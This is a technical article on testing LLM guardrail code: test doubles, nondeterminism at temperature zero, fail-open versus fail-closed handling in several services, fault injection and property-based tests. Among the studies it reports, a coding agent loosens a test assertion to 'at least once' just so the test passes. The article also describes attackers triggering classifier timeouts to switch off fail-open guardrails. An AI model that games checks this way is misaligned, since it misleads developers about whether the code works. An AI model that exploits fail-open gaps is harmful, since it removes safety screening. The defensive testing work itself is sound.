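Agents are good at trying standard awkward inputs. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) found that agents' test files contained nearly twice the variety of values such as zero, null and the empty list. They counted only values written directly into the test code, so the real difference may be smaller. An empty verdict would expose the prefix fault if an agent thought to try it, but a standard list of awkward values does not include a password split between two chunks.

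Other habits are less helpful. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) analysed 5,000 runs in which agents repaired software. Every model whose tests were examined wrote more print statements than assertions. Printing a value helps an agent understand a bug, but a test that only prints will pass whatever the value is. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents are more likely than other contributors to add mocks, a kind of test double. A double that returns "safe" whatever it receives will never reveal that the program failed to send the attachments.

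A more serious problem arises when an agent infers what code should do from the code itself. Zhao and colleagues had 11 language models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods, each of which had a faulty and a corrected version. One method should return "true" when two pieces of text contain the same characters, but the faulty version returns "false" if they are stored as different types of object. The same model wrote a test that expected "true" when given the corrected version and one that expected "false" when given the faulty version.

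The same thing could easily happen with the exception fault. An agent that reads the small guardrail will see that a classifier error leads to a normal answer, and may write a test that requires this behavior. The test would be much stricter than checking that "the reply is a string", but worse, because it would fail as soon as someone fixed the fault. Human developers can make the same mistake if they copy the expected result from the program's current output.

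When the models worked from correct code, those whose tests covered more branches also detected more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, but the correlation was weak when they worked from faulty code. The 0.86 figure comes from only 13 model configurations, all from 2025 or earlier. Among tests by a single model, the correlation was typically below 0.2 even with correct code. A developer who asks an agent to test an existing guardrail is usually in the faulty-code situation, because nobody yet knows whether the code is correct.

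An agent can write better tests if it has more to work from than the code under test. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator that uses coverage to choose its next target. It also gives the language model guidance and code that show what the program's components require of one another, such as the fields in a model's reply or the order of calls. Of 250 historical bugs in the agents they studied, it detected 43, while the best general-purpose generator detected 2. It also found 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions, of which 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted.

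## How can a test stand in for the model?

The three tests of the small guardrail missed its faults partly because their doubles were so simple. Developers would need doubles less if the real classifier always gave the same text the same verdict. Setting the model's temperature to zero, as is often suggested, does not make a hosted model repeatable.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly those probabilities favor the higher scores. In the standard formula, which appears in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*) at temperature *T*. If "safe" scores 2, "unsafe" scores 1 and every other token has a negligible probability, the model picks "safe" 73% of the time at a temperature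 of 1 and 99.995% of the time at 0.1. At zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

However, the scores can differ between identical requests. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer working from left to right gets 0 for 0.1 + 10^20 − 10^20, but it gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, that difference can change which one is chosen and all the text after it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* adds that successive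 requests to a hosted model are likely to run on different chips.

The effect can be large in long replies. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports an experiment by Thinking Machines in which Qwen3-235B answered the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different replies. The first difference appeared at around the 103rd token. When the researchers changed the software so that it did its arithmetic the same way for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. A company that runs its own model can make this change, but the customers of a hosted model can't.

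A verdict is only a few tokens long, so it has fewer chances to vary. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of noise has little effect on tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1, but a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A classifier is therefore likely to be stable on clear cases and less stable on borderline ones. A test suite with a few borderline requests may occasionally fail even when the code hasn't changed.

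In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), identical requests at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 9% with a small Llama model. Both models are old, but some newer ones don't let users control the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 does not let users choose one. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts a temperature setting.

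Even a perfectly repeatable model would be a poor tool for testing the code around it, because a working classifier rarely times out or returns an empty reply when a test needs it to. A test double replaces the model and lets the tester trigger these failures or choose any other reply.

### Stubs, fakes and mocks

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* points out that developers often call every kind of double a mock, although testers distinguish several. The simplest useful kind is a stub, which gives replies the tester fixed in advance. The classifier that always returns "unsafe" in the earlier test is a stub. A stub is enough to check what the program does with a given verdict, but it ignores its input, so that test would still pass if the function sent the classifier an empty string.

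A fake model follows simple rules. A fake classifier often needs only one, which is to flag any content containing a marker word that would never occur by chance.

```
function marker_classifier(content):
    if content contains "MARKER-7391":
        return "unsafe"
    return "safe"

test "refuses a harmful attachment":
    reply = run(text = "Please summarise this file.",
                attachments = ["MARKER-7391"],
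                classify = marker_classifier,
                model = sends ["some answer"])
    assert reply equals REFUSAL
```

This test exposes the attachment fault. The function passes only the request text to the fake, which finds no marker and returns "safe". The user then receives "some answer", and the assertion fails. The same test would pass with a stub that always returns "unsafe", because the function would refuse the request even though nothing had checked the attachment.

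The tester can put the marker anywhere harmful content might be, such as the last line of a long document or an earlier message in the conversation. If the code drops that part before calling the classifier, the test fails. The suite also needs a test without the marker, in which the answer must get through, because otherwise a function that refuses everything would pass. A marker test can't show whether the real classifier would recognise harmful content in the same place.

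A mock, in the strict sense, also checks how the program called it. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that may attempt a payment up to three times if the bank does not respond. The mock times out on the first call and approves the second. A correct program stops there, but a faulty one makes a third call. Both programs report a successful payment, so only a check on the number of calls reveals the fault.

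Agno, a framework for building AI agents, treated a temperature of 0 as if the developer had not set one (*Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output*, 2026). It left the value out of the request, so the service used its default of about 1. A mock could have caught this fault by checking that the outgoing request contained a zero. A stub would not have revealed it, because it would have sent the same reply with or without the setting.

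Checks on calls can also be too strict. Suppose a developer fixes the attachment fault by calling the classifier once for the text and once for each file. The marker test now passes, but a mock that requires exactly one call fails even though the guardrail works. It is usually better to check the outcome with a fake and use mocks for details that the outcome does not show, such as the settings in a request.

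Whichever kind of double the tester chooses, the code it replaces does not run in the test. In the small guardrail, `classify` returns the raw reply, so the line that reads the verdict still runs when a double replaces `classify`. But the real `classify` probably also fills in the detector's template, and the double skips that step. If the double replaces only the network connection to the model, the template code runs too. The test can then check, for instance, that a prompt for judging a user's message leaves out the chatbot's answer, as Meta requires for Llama Guard 4.

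### Recorded replies and generated ones

A developer can also call the real model once, save the reply and play it back in later tests. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) mentions this reuse as a way to make a program built on a language model repeatable. The recording contains details that someone writing a stub might leave out. If the live classifier puts a blank line before its verdict, the recording includes that line, and a test that replays an "unsafe" verdict with the blank line exposes the prefix fault.

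Ning and colleagues object that recording requires a working dependency. They cite an earlier study in which 83% of the tests that used mocks did so because the real component was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. This is less of a problem for a hosted model, which is usually available but slow, costly and variable. The greater limitation is that a recording covers only what happened while the recorder was running. A thousand ordinary conversations may not include a malformed verdict. A recording also matches only one request, so developers have to make a new one when they change the prompt.

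A generator of arbitrary replies has the opposite strengths. It returns random text as the verdict, including empty text, odd capitals and stray symbols. The test asserts that the user gets a refusal unless the verdict is exactly "safe", which exposes the prefix fault almost immediately.

But random replies contain no information about what the real classifier returns. If the live service begins every reply with a blank line, a function that accepts only the exact word "safe" will pass the test and then refuse every customer. Replaying one recorded "safe" verdict would reveal the mistake.

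### What developers can use

Developers can create doubles with existing libraries, such as `unittest.mock` in Python's standard library, Mockito for Java and Sinon.JS for JavaScript. With Mockito, a test can set a double to time out on its first call and answer on its second, then check how many calls the program made and what values it passed. These libraries are designed for any kind of component, so developers still have to supply realistic model replies.

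Tools made specially for AI agents offered less help, according to a survey in a January 2026 paper by Kohl and colleagues, who call it non-exhaustive. Products such as LangSmith, MLflow and Microsoft AutoGen recorded an agent's behaviour but did not support tests below the level of the whole application. The survey partly motivates the researchers' own framework, but a later article supports it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) still lists reusable test doubles and reliable replay of recorded runs among agent developers' needs.

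Kohl and colleagues, of BMW and Amazon Web Services, combine three techniques. Their framework records a trace of each exchange with the user, logging every model call, tool call and use of memory separately. A test double with the same interface as the model replaces it and returns replies that the tester has scripted. Assertions then check the trace, for example to confirm that the agent called a certain tool with certain values. The tester can switch from scripted replies to the real model partway through a conversation.

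In their first case study, an agent helps drivers with their cars. The test starts with a scripted conversation in which the agent offers to diagnose the vehicle, calls two tools and reports that everything is fine. The driver then asks for winter tyres, and the real model takes over. The test passes if the trace shows that the agent looked up free appointments and booked one to install winter tyres. The wording of the agent's answer does not affect the result, so testers can translate the driver's messages and run the same test in other languages.

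The second agent helps engineers find the cause of failures in cloud services. One test checks that the agent looks at the system's architecture before it reads the logs, because many services produce similar error messages. In another, test doubles replace the agent's tools and return the symptoms of a removed or changed network rule. The test checks whether the agent identifies that cause, and the team does not have to break a real test account to run it.

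Both case studies are demonstrations. Kohl and colleagues say that traces helped them find the causes of failures faster, but they do not report how many faults their tests caught or how much time they saved. They call for a larger study with measurements, and they warn that an integration test in which doubles replace every component provides little information about how the real components fit together.

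This approach would work for a fault like the one in the browser agent Skyvern, where the code that clicks links never reads the policy engine's decision. A test could script a model reply that proposes a forbidden click, keep the real policy engine, and assert that the trace contains a denial and no click.

### When the double is wrong

The main objection to test doubles is that they build in their author's assumptions about the model. A developer who expects only "safe" and "unsafe" in lower case will write both the parser and the stub on that assumption. The tests will pass, but the live classifier may still return "Unsafe". More tests of the same kind would not help, because they would all repeat the mistake.

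A test double that was accurate at first can also become wrong when the model changes. Hasan and colleagues give an invented example of a home assistant that turns on the lights when someone says it is too dark to read. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes asks whether the person would like a lamp on instead. A test that replays a reply from before the update would still pass. The effect of a setting can change too. A mock may confirm that the program sends a temperature of 0, even though the current model ignores it.

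Doubles also tend to behave better than real services. For example, the model double that sent the secret in one piece hid the chunk fault.

Ning and colleagues measured how faithful AI-written doubles are. They collected 165 sets of tests for real Java and Python projects, checked or wrote the doubles in them, then removed the doubles and had six language models and three coding agents fill them back in. They compared the results with the originals on which components the test replaced, what replies the doubles gave, and which checks the test made on calls. The table gives the average agreement as an F1 score, which combines how much of the original the AI reproduced with how much of its own output was correct.

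| Language and author | Components replaced | Replies | Checks on calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, models alone | 77.7% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| Java, agents | 83.6% | 68.8% | 62.4% |
| Python, models alone | 84.1% | 67.6% | 72.4% |
| Python, agents | 82.2% | 49.5% | 44.6% |

The agents could run the tests and correct their work, which helped them produce tests that passed. In Java, the model DeepSeek completed 44% of the tests successfully by itself, and the three agents built on it completed 71–89%. But a test can pass even when its double is wrong. In one case the original test required exactly two calls. Claude Code first wrote a check for one call, and when the test failed, it changed the check to "at least once". The new test passed, but it could no longer detect extra calls. Doubling the agents' time limit from five minutes to ten produced more passing tests but did not increase the number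 of faithful doubles.

In another example, similar to the marker test, the original test double returned "false" for most inputs and "true" for one particular combination. An agent replaced it with a double that returned "true" for everything. If the same happened to the marker classifier, the test for attachments would still pass, but it would no longer show whether the classifier had checked them.

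The researchers also planted faults in the way programs called their dependencies, such as a missing call or a changed value. They kept only the faults that the original checks on calls had caught. In Python, DeepSeek's passing tests caught 97.5% of these faults, while passing tests from the agents built on DeepSeek caught between 70% and 90%. The comparison is rough because different tests passed in each case.

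The study probably overstates the problem somewhat. It counts any departure from the original as an error, even when an agent uses a real object where the original had a double, which can be a reasonable choice. The planted faults also favour the original tests by design. But the doubles stood in for ordinary components such as databases and web services. A double for a language model may be harder to get right, because the model has no source code that an agent could use to work out its replies.

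Coding agents' heavier use of doubles gives such errors more chances to occur. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Of the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added doubles, compared with 26% of the others. The study identified doubles by words such as "mock" and "fake" in the code and did not judge whether each one was necessary, so the heavier use may not be overuse. It recommends that teams put guidance on mocking in the instruction files their agents read. For a guardrail, one useful instruction would be that a double for the detector must examine the content it receives.

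### Checking doubles against the live service

The most direct answer to the objection is to keep testing the assumptions behind the doubles. A contract test sends a few requests to the live service and checks that it still behaves as the doubles assume:

```
contract test "the classifier keeps its reply format":
    for each text in [a greeting, a harmful request, a long document]:
        verdict = live_classifier(text)
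        assert first line of verdict is "safe" or "unsafe"
```

The test should mostly check the form of the reply, because the verdict may vary. Hackage's *Changelog for claude-1.3.1* records that a library for calling Claude gained live tests for several features of the service, and that the next release fixed a test that had failed intermittently because the model's behaviour varied. One or two unmistakable cases are still worth including, because if the classifier calls an obviously harmful request "safe", the program may be putting the text in a field that the service no longer reads.

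A team can run these tests on a schedule, such as nightly, and again before it switches to a new model. Running them after every code change would cost more and would hold up unrelated work whenever the provider had an outage. Running the same assertions against the doubles also helps, because if the live service fails them and the double passes, the double is out of date. Contract tests can't catch a change that comes and goes between two runs, and they are unlikely to catch a reply that occurs once in a hundred thousand requests.

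An easier precaution for recorded replies is to check each one against a schema, a precise description of the permitted format. For Llama Guard 4, the schema would describe the two-line format explained earlier. The developer should take the schema from the provider's current documentation, because one copied from the program's own parser would repeat any mistake in the parser. Storing the date and the model's version with each recording also helps, because a test can then fail when the program has moved to a newer version. A schema check finds recordings in an old format, but it can't detect that a new model gives a different verdict in the same format.

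Some doubles are designed to misbehave. One might return "UNSAFE", an empty reply, a refusal to judge, a category that does not exist, or "safe" followed by a paragraph explaining why the content is unsafe. Another might stream the main model's reply one character at a time, which would expose the chunk fault in the small guardrail. The developer has to know how the program should handle these cases, but not whether the real service ever produces them. A handwritten list includes only the bad replies that someone has thought of, so it is worth adding a generator to produce others.

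## What should happen when part of the guardrail fails, and how is that tested?

A test double can simulate a classifier that times out or returns nonsense. The test also needs an expected result, so someone first has to decide what the program should do when it can't get a verdict. A guardrail fails open if it lets the request through without a verdict, and fails closed if it refuses the request.

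### The case for each

Failing open keeps the service running during a classifier outage. Most people who write to a shop's chatbot ask harmless questions, so refusing everything would turn away many customers to stop a few bad requests. The main model may also decline some of the bad requests by itself.

Failing closed makes more sense when a single bad action can do lasting damage. In authorised cybersecurity work, for example, an agent may probe or change real computer systems. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for agent developers, tells them to fail closed in this work if the review of a proposed action times out or becomes unavailable.

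A rough calculation can help decide whether a guardrail should fail open or closed. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *H* the loss from letting one through, and *R* the loss from refusing a harmless one. During an outage, the average loss per request is *h* × *H* if the guardrail fails open and (1 − *h*) × *R* if it fails closed. Failing closed is therefore better when *H*/*R* is greater than (1 − *h*)/*h*. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, failing closed is better only if letting that request through does more than 999 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. That is probably true of an agent that could delete a customer database, but it may not be true of a chatbot that could say something rude.

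The calculation assumes that failures affect harmful and harmless requests alike, but an attacker may be able to change that. If a very long document makes the classifier time out, the attacker can attach one to every request and switch off a guardrail that fails open. If the guardrail fails closed instead, an attacker who overloads the classifier can shut down the service for everyone.

A program can make different choices for different requests. During an outage, the shop's chatbot could keep answering questions about opening hours but hold back refunds. A program could also fall back on a simpler check. OpenAI's *Running agents* includes sample code for a guardrail that asks a model whether a question is maths homework. If the model gives no answer, the code searches the question for phrases such as "solve for x". This search catches less homework than the model would, but more than having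 no check.

### What major services do

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for running language models, fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the content filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering". The response has the status code 200, which normally means success, but its `content_filter_results` field contains an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises customers to check for this object. A program that checks only `finish_reason`, the field that reports whether the filter removed something, will treat an unfiltered answer as one that passed the filter. Customers who want their application to fail closed can write the code for that themselves.

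When Google's screening service, Model Armor, fails, the result depends on which Google product is using it. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening and continues if Model Armor is unavailable in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error, which can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses. In blocking mode, the platform still reports permission and quota errors, and a request fails if the customer's saved filter settings don't exist in the region. A developer who tests the integration by removing a permission could therefore conclude that it fails closed, although it would fail open in a real outage. Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* lets customers choose what happens when Model Armor fails, and the default is to reject the request.

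LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many companies' models, can call an outside guardrail service first. By default it fails closed, but LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* documents two settings that relax this. One lets requests through only when the guardrail service is unreachable. The other lets them through after any error, including a reply that LiteLLM can't parse, although a valid "blocked" verdict still blocks the request. LiteLLM logs every such bypass at its critical level, so a company can count them. The documentation recommends the broader setting only to customers who need availability more than security.

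OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, also fails closed when a guardrail raises an error. In the JavaScript version, the run stops with a `GuardrailExecutionError`, which the developer's code can catch.

Combining two services can hide a failure. Fiddler sells a guardrail that plugs into LiteLLM. In its sample configuration, LiteLLM blocks the request if it can't reach Fiddler, but if a check inside Fiddler times out or fails, Fiddler allows the request by default. LiteLLM would then presumably receive a valid reply with no objection, so its fail-closed setting would not be triggered.

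### Failures that turn into approvals

Weng and colleagues found 146 fail-open gaps, in which a default took the place of a rejection, across 30 of the 40 systems. They judged 130 constraints "conflicting", meaning that the program allows what the constraint forbids, and 57 of these were fail-open gaps.

Only one of the 146 gaps lies on a threat chain, which suggests that most do little harm. Some of the defaults are safe. In JARVIS, for instance, no tool runs if the reply lacks a "yes". But the researchers excluded any gap that needs a non-default configuration, which seems to exclude guardrails that users have to switch on.

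One such guardrail is a policy gate in Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant. Before the assistant runs a tool, the gate has a model check the call against a security policy. The model can approve the call, reject it or leave the decision to the user. The gate's code can return a decision in six places, and five of them allow the call. The gate allows the call if the model's reply is empty or does not parse, or if the request to the model fails. Only a reply that parses can lead to a denial.

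Gemini CLI has two further guards that deny a call if a checker raises an error, but neither of them ever fires. A simplified version of the code shows why:

```
function policy_gate(tool_call):
    try:
        return parse(ask_model(tool_call))
    on error:
        return ALLOW

function guard(tool_call):
    try:
        return policy_gate(tool_call)
    on error:
        return DENY
```

The last line of `guard` never runs because `policy_gate` catches every error first and returns an ordinary approval. The program then can't distinguish an outage from a call the model checked and approved.

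A unit test of `guard` would miss this fault. If a test double for `policy_gate` raises an error, `guard` correctly returns DENY and the test passes. To find the fault, a test has to make the model call fail while running the real `policy_gate` and `guard`. Weng and colleagues recommend that parsers raise an error when they fail and that guards return an explicit denial. A separate result for "the check failed" would also work, since each caller could then decide how to handle it.

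Some guardrails fail closed for one kind of failure and open for another. STORM's topic filter rejects a topic if the call to the model raises an error but approves it if the model's reply is unrecognisable, so a developer who tested only the error would think the filter was safe. The sample guardrail in OpenAI's guide to guardrails and human review stops a request only if `isMathHomework` is exactly true, so it treats a missing answer as harmless. Missing answers may be rare in practice, because the SDK raises an error when a model's output is malformed, but developers often copy sample code into programs where more is at stake.

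### Breaking one part at a time

In fault injection, a tester deliberately makes one component fail and checks what the rest of the program does. The method is useful for testing error handlers because they seldom run in ordinary use. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) analyzes production failures in distributed data systems. Weng and colleagues cite it in connection with programs whose checks break on failure paths.

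Developers of AI agents do little testing of this kind. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests concerned requirements such as security, speed and resilience, and most of those were about security. They add that agent frameworks rarely let testers inject faults. Researchers have begun to address this with ReliabilityBench, which disrupts the infrastructure that a single agent depends on, and MAS-FIRE, which classifies the faults of systems with several agents. According to Huo and colleagues, no one has yet produced a single list of faults, or a single way to inject them, that covers all the layers of an agent.

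Testers of guardrail code don't need such a framework, because test doubles can produce the faults and one general rule supplies the expected result. The rule is that no fault may make the guardrail more permissive than it would be if everything worked. Suppose the guardrail can block a request, ask the user or allow the request, in order from strictest to most permissive. If the working guardrail would block a request, it must also block it during any fault. If it would ask the user, it may ask or block during a fault, but it must not allow the request.

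The test needs a request that the working guardrail refuses, such as one containing the marker word. The earlier test of a classifier error used the text "hello", which a working guardrail answers anyway, so answering it during an outage does not break the rule.

For the small guardrail, doubles for the classifier can produce eight faults:

| Injected fault | What the double does | Fault it exposes in the code |
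|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Raises a timeout error | Exception fault |
| Exception | Raises some other error | Exception fault |
| Rate limit | Raises the error for too many requests | Exception fault |
| Partial outage | Raises an error on every second call | Exception fault |
| Empty reply | Returns an empty string | Prefix fault |
| Truncated reply | Returns "uns" | Prefix fault |
| Unparseable verdict | Returns an error page from a web server | Prefix fault |
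| Unknown label | Returns "needs review" | Prefix fault |

A single test can run through the whole list:

```
for each fault in FAULTS:
    test "no fault lets a harmful request through":
        healthy = run(text = "MARKER-7391",
                      classify = marker_classifier,
                      model = sends ["some answer"])
        assert healthy equals REFUSAL

        repeat twice:
            faulty = run(text = "MARKER-7391",
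                         classify = fault,
                         model = sends ["some answer"])
            assert faulty equals REFUSAL
```

The first assertion confirms that the working guardrail would refuse the request. The test then sends the request twice with the faulty double, so that a partial outage affects at least one of the two calls. The current code fails the test for all eight faults because the user receives "some answer" each time.

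Four of the failures come from the exception fault, where the function sets the verdict to "safe" after an error. The repair is short:

```
    on error:
        send REFUSAL
        return
```

The test now passes for the timeout, the exception, the rate limit and the partial outage. It still fails for the other four, because the prefix fault remains. The old test, which checked that the reply was a string, passes before and after the repair.

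A real program should probably tell the user to try again later instead of sending the usual refusal. It should also log a check that failed to run separately from a harmful request, or an outage will look like a wave of attacks. The test can then accept either message, as long as the main model's answer does not appear.

### Harmless requests and deliberate exceptions

As with the marker test, the suite also needs to send a harmless request, with the same faults injected. If the program has a backup detector, the user should get an answer. If it has no backup and fails closed, the user should get the message about trying later. Once the fault is over, the next harmless request must succeed. This checks that the program hasn't stored the failure and kept refusing.

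A team that makes an exception to the rule and fails open should test exactly which failures the exception covers. With LiteLLM's narrower setting, for example, a harmful request may get through when the guardrail service is unreachable but not when the service returns a malformed reply. The team needs a test for each case, because a small change to the error handling could easily let requests through after malformed replies too.

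### Faults in other places

The classifier is only one of the components that can fail. The tester should go through the path of a request and inject each fault at every point where it could occur:

- Where several detectors vote and the strictest decision wins, one of them can fail. If the code drops the missing vote, the remaining detectors may all say "allow".
- The main model can break off partway through a reply. If the program then switches to a backup model, the new reply must go through the same output checks.
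- The function that removes secrets can raise an error. In the small guardrail nothing catches this error, so the program stops before it sends the chunk, which is safe but accidental. A test would protect against a later change that sends the raw chunk instead.
- Writing to the log can fail just before the program sends a refusal. The user must still not receive the answer.

For an agent, the test also has to check what the program did, because the reply may not reveal it. By default, the Agents SDK runs its input guardrails at the same time as the main model. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may therefore have used tools before a guardrail triggers. The same must be true when a guardrail fails. The run ends with an error and the user receives no answer, but the agent may already have sent an email. A test can replace the email tool with a fake that records its calls, and assert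 that there were none. Developers can also set the guardrail to finish before the model starts, which delays the reply.

Recovery code can introduce new faults. In the Agents SDK, input guardrails run only on the first user input of a run. If one fails and the program resumes from its saved state, the guardrail does not run again, so the developer has to restart with the original input. A test can make the guardrail fail once, let the program recover, and assert that the program still refuses a request containing the marker.

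Retries need similar care. LiteLLM can resend a check if the connection drops or the guardrail takes too long to answer, but it never retries a "blocked" verdict. A program that retried blocked verdicts would give a harmful request several chances to get through. Suppose the detector recognises a certain harmful request 90% of the time, independently on each try. If the program accepts the first "safe" in up to three tries, the request gets through 27% of the time instead of 10%. A test double that returns "unsafe" on the first call and "safe" on the second would expose this mistake.

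Each retry adds to the wait. With a five-second limit per attempt and one retry, a LiteLLM check can take ten seconds before the program gives up. Tests need a test double that never replies, because a program without a time limit would neither refuse the request nor answer it.

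## How does property-based testing check a rule for every input?

The fault-injection test above covers eight failures that someone thought of, but its expected result is a general rule that also applies to inputs nobody has thought of. In property-based testing, the developer writes such a rule as a property, which is a statement that must be true for every input of a given kind. The developer also writes a generator, which is code that produces random inputs of that kind. A library then runs the program on many of these inputs and looks for a counterexample, an input for which the property is false.

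The method became popular through QuickCheck, a library from 2000 for the programming language Haskell, and most major languages now have something similar. The leading library for Python is Hypothesis. Its creator writes in Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* (2019) that he has been trying since 2015 to bring the method into the mainstream.

A property-based test approximates checking every input by checking a sample, because no library can try them all. Hypothesis checks 100 inputs by default. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the full goal as pre(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) for all *x*. This means that whenever *x* is a valid input, the property *P* must hold for *x* and the program's output *f*(*x*).

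### Finding the prefix fault

The small guardrail still has its prefix fault, so it treats any verdict that doesn't start with "unsafe" as approval. A property-based test can require the exact verdict "safe" instead:

```
property test "only the verdict 'safe' lets an answer through":
    for any verdict from any_text:
        reply = run(text = "hello",
                    classify = always returns verdict,
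                    model = sends ["some answer"])
        if verdict equals "safe":
            assert reply equals "some answer"
        otherwise:
            assert reply equals REFUSAL
```

The generator `any_text` returns random text of any length, including zero. Suppose the first verdict it returns is "ð4 k". The guardrail doesn't find "unsafe" at the start and sends "some answer", so the test fails on its first input. The library then shrinks the verdict by trying shorter and simpler versions and keeping any that still make the test fail. It might go from "ð4 k" to "4 k", then to "k", and finally to the empty string. The library then reports to the developer that the test fails when the classifier returns nothing.

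A hasty developer might add a special case for empty replies. The next run would fail again, this time with a single character such as "0", which makes it clearer that the condition is the wrong way round. The proper repair is to test for approval:

```
    if verdict does not equal "safe":
        send REFUSAL
        return
```

The four malformed replies that still got through in the fault-injection test now lead to a refusal as well.

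The new test's first assertion may never run, because random text is hardly ever "safe". The developer can fix this with `@example`, which adds an input that the library always tries before the random ones, according to Hypothesis' *API Reference*. Adding "safe" makes the first assertion run every time. Adding the empty string as well turns the counterexample into a regression test, which fails if the old fault comes back.

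Hypothesis also automatically saves failing inputs in a folder on the developer's computer. Since April 2026, it has excluded this folder from version control by default (Hypothesis, *Changelog*, 2026), so colleagues don't receive the saved inputs unless someone changes the setting. They do receive explicit examples, because those are part of the test code.

### How shrinking works

A random counterexample often contains irrelevant detail. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, 2026) gives one for a faulty search tree, a structure that stores values for quick lookup. The tree has 31 nodes, but one of them is enough to trigger the fault.

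With QuickCheck, the developer supplies a function that lists smaller versions of an input. The library tries them in order, moves to the first one that still fails, and repeats this until none of the smaller versions fails. The result is not always the smallest possible counterexample. A smaller version may also be invalid, which can make the test fail for the wrong reason.

Hypothesis records the random choices the generator made, simplifies them and runs the generator again. Every smaller input is therefore one the generator could have produced, and the developer doesn't have to write shrinking code. Keles and colleagues compared QuickCheck with two Haskell libraries that, like Hypothesis, shrink through the generator. QuickCheck was usually faster, and its final counterexamples were about as good.

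Shrinking can also reveal exactly where a fault begins. In *Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026), a planted bug makes an addition function go wrong only when the first number is above 10,000. Hypothesis reported the failing inputs 10,001 and 1.

### Properties for guardrail code

The following properties should apply to most guardrails:

| Property | What the test generates | A fault it catches |
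|---|---|---|
| Every reply from the detector leads to a defined action | Any text as the verdict | An unknown label crashes the parser or leaves the action blank |
| Nothing reaches the user unchecked | Answers sent by every available route | Streamed answers skip the output check |
| Redacting twice gives the same result as redacting once | Text containing secrets and pieces of secrets | Removing one secret creates another |
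| A refusal contains none of the blocked text | Requests and answers that the detector rejects | The refusal quotes the request, or includes the start of the answer |
| The program logs every decision exactly once | Requests combined with errors and retries | An error skips the log, or a retry writes a second entry |

To test the second property, a double for the detector can keep a list of everything it has approved. The test then asserts that each piece of text the user received is on the list.

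The redaction property catches an easily overlooked fault, in which deleting one key creates another. Suppose a function deletes every key of the form "SECRET-12345" and receives the text "SECRSECRET-12345ET-12345". Deleting the key in the middle joins the two ends into "SECRET-12345". A second pass would delete that key too, so redacting twice gives a different result from redacting once, and the test fails. Replacing each key with a fixed label avoids the problem.

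Checking that a refusal doesn't contain the blocked text can raise false alarms. If the blocked text is the single letter "a", almost any refusal will contain it. A better test puts a marker in the blocked text and searches the refusal for that marker.

A guardrail that refuses every request and a redaction function that never changes anything would together satisfy the whole table, though both are useless. The suite therefore also needs to check, for instance, that approved answers arrive intact and that keys disappear from the text. *Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such loopholes. One AI agent writes a property, and a second tries to write an obviously wrong program that satisfies it. For example, a function that always returns the same ordered list satisfies the property "the output is in order" without sorting its input. When the second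 agent succeeds, the first has to strengthen the property. The system found 45 previously unknown bugs in widely used Python libraries, all confirmed by the libraries' developers.

Some rules, called metamorphic relations, compare the program's results on two related inputs, such as a request and a reworded version of it. A property-based testing library can generate these inputs too.

### The odds of finding a fault

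Let *p* be the share of generated inputs that trigger a fault. A single input misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The test therefore finds the fault with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, that probability is about 63% for 100 inputs and 99% for 500. A 95% chance of finding the fault requires about 3/*p* inputs.

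For the same fault, *p* can vary greatly between generators. Suppose the developer had repaired the small guardrail by allowing any verdict that starts with "safe". The reply "safety violation" would then get through. If a generator picks each character uniformly from the 95 printable ones on an English keyboard, a text starts with "safe" about once in 81 million tries. A test with 100 inputs would find the fault about once in 800,000 runs. If one input in five is instead the word "safe" followed by other text, a test with only 20 inputs would find the fault about 99% of the time.

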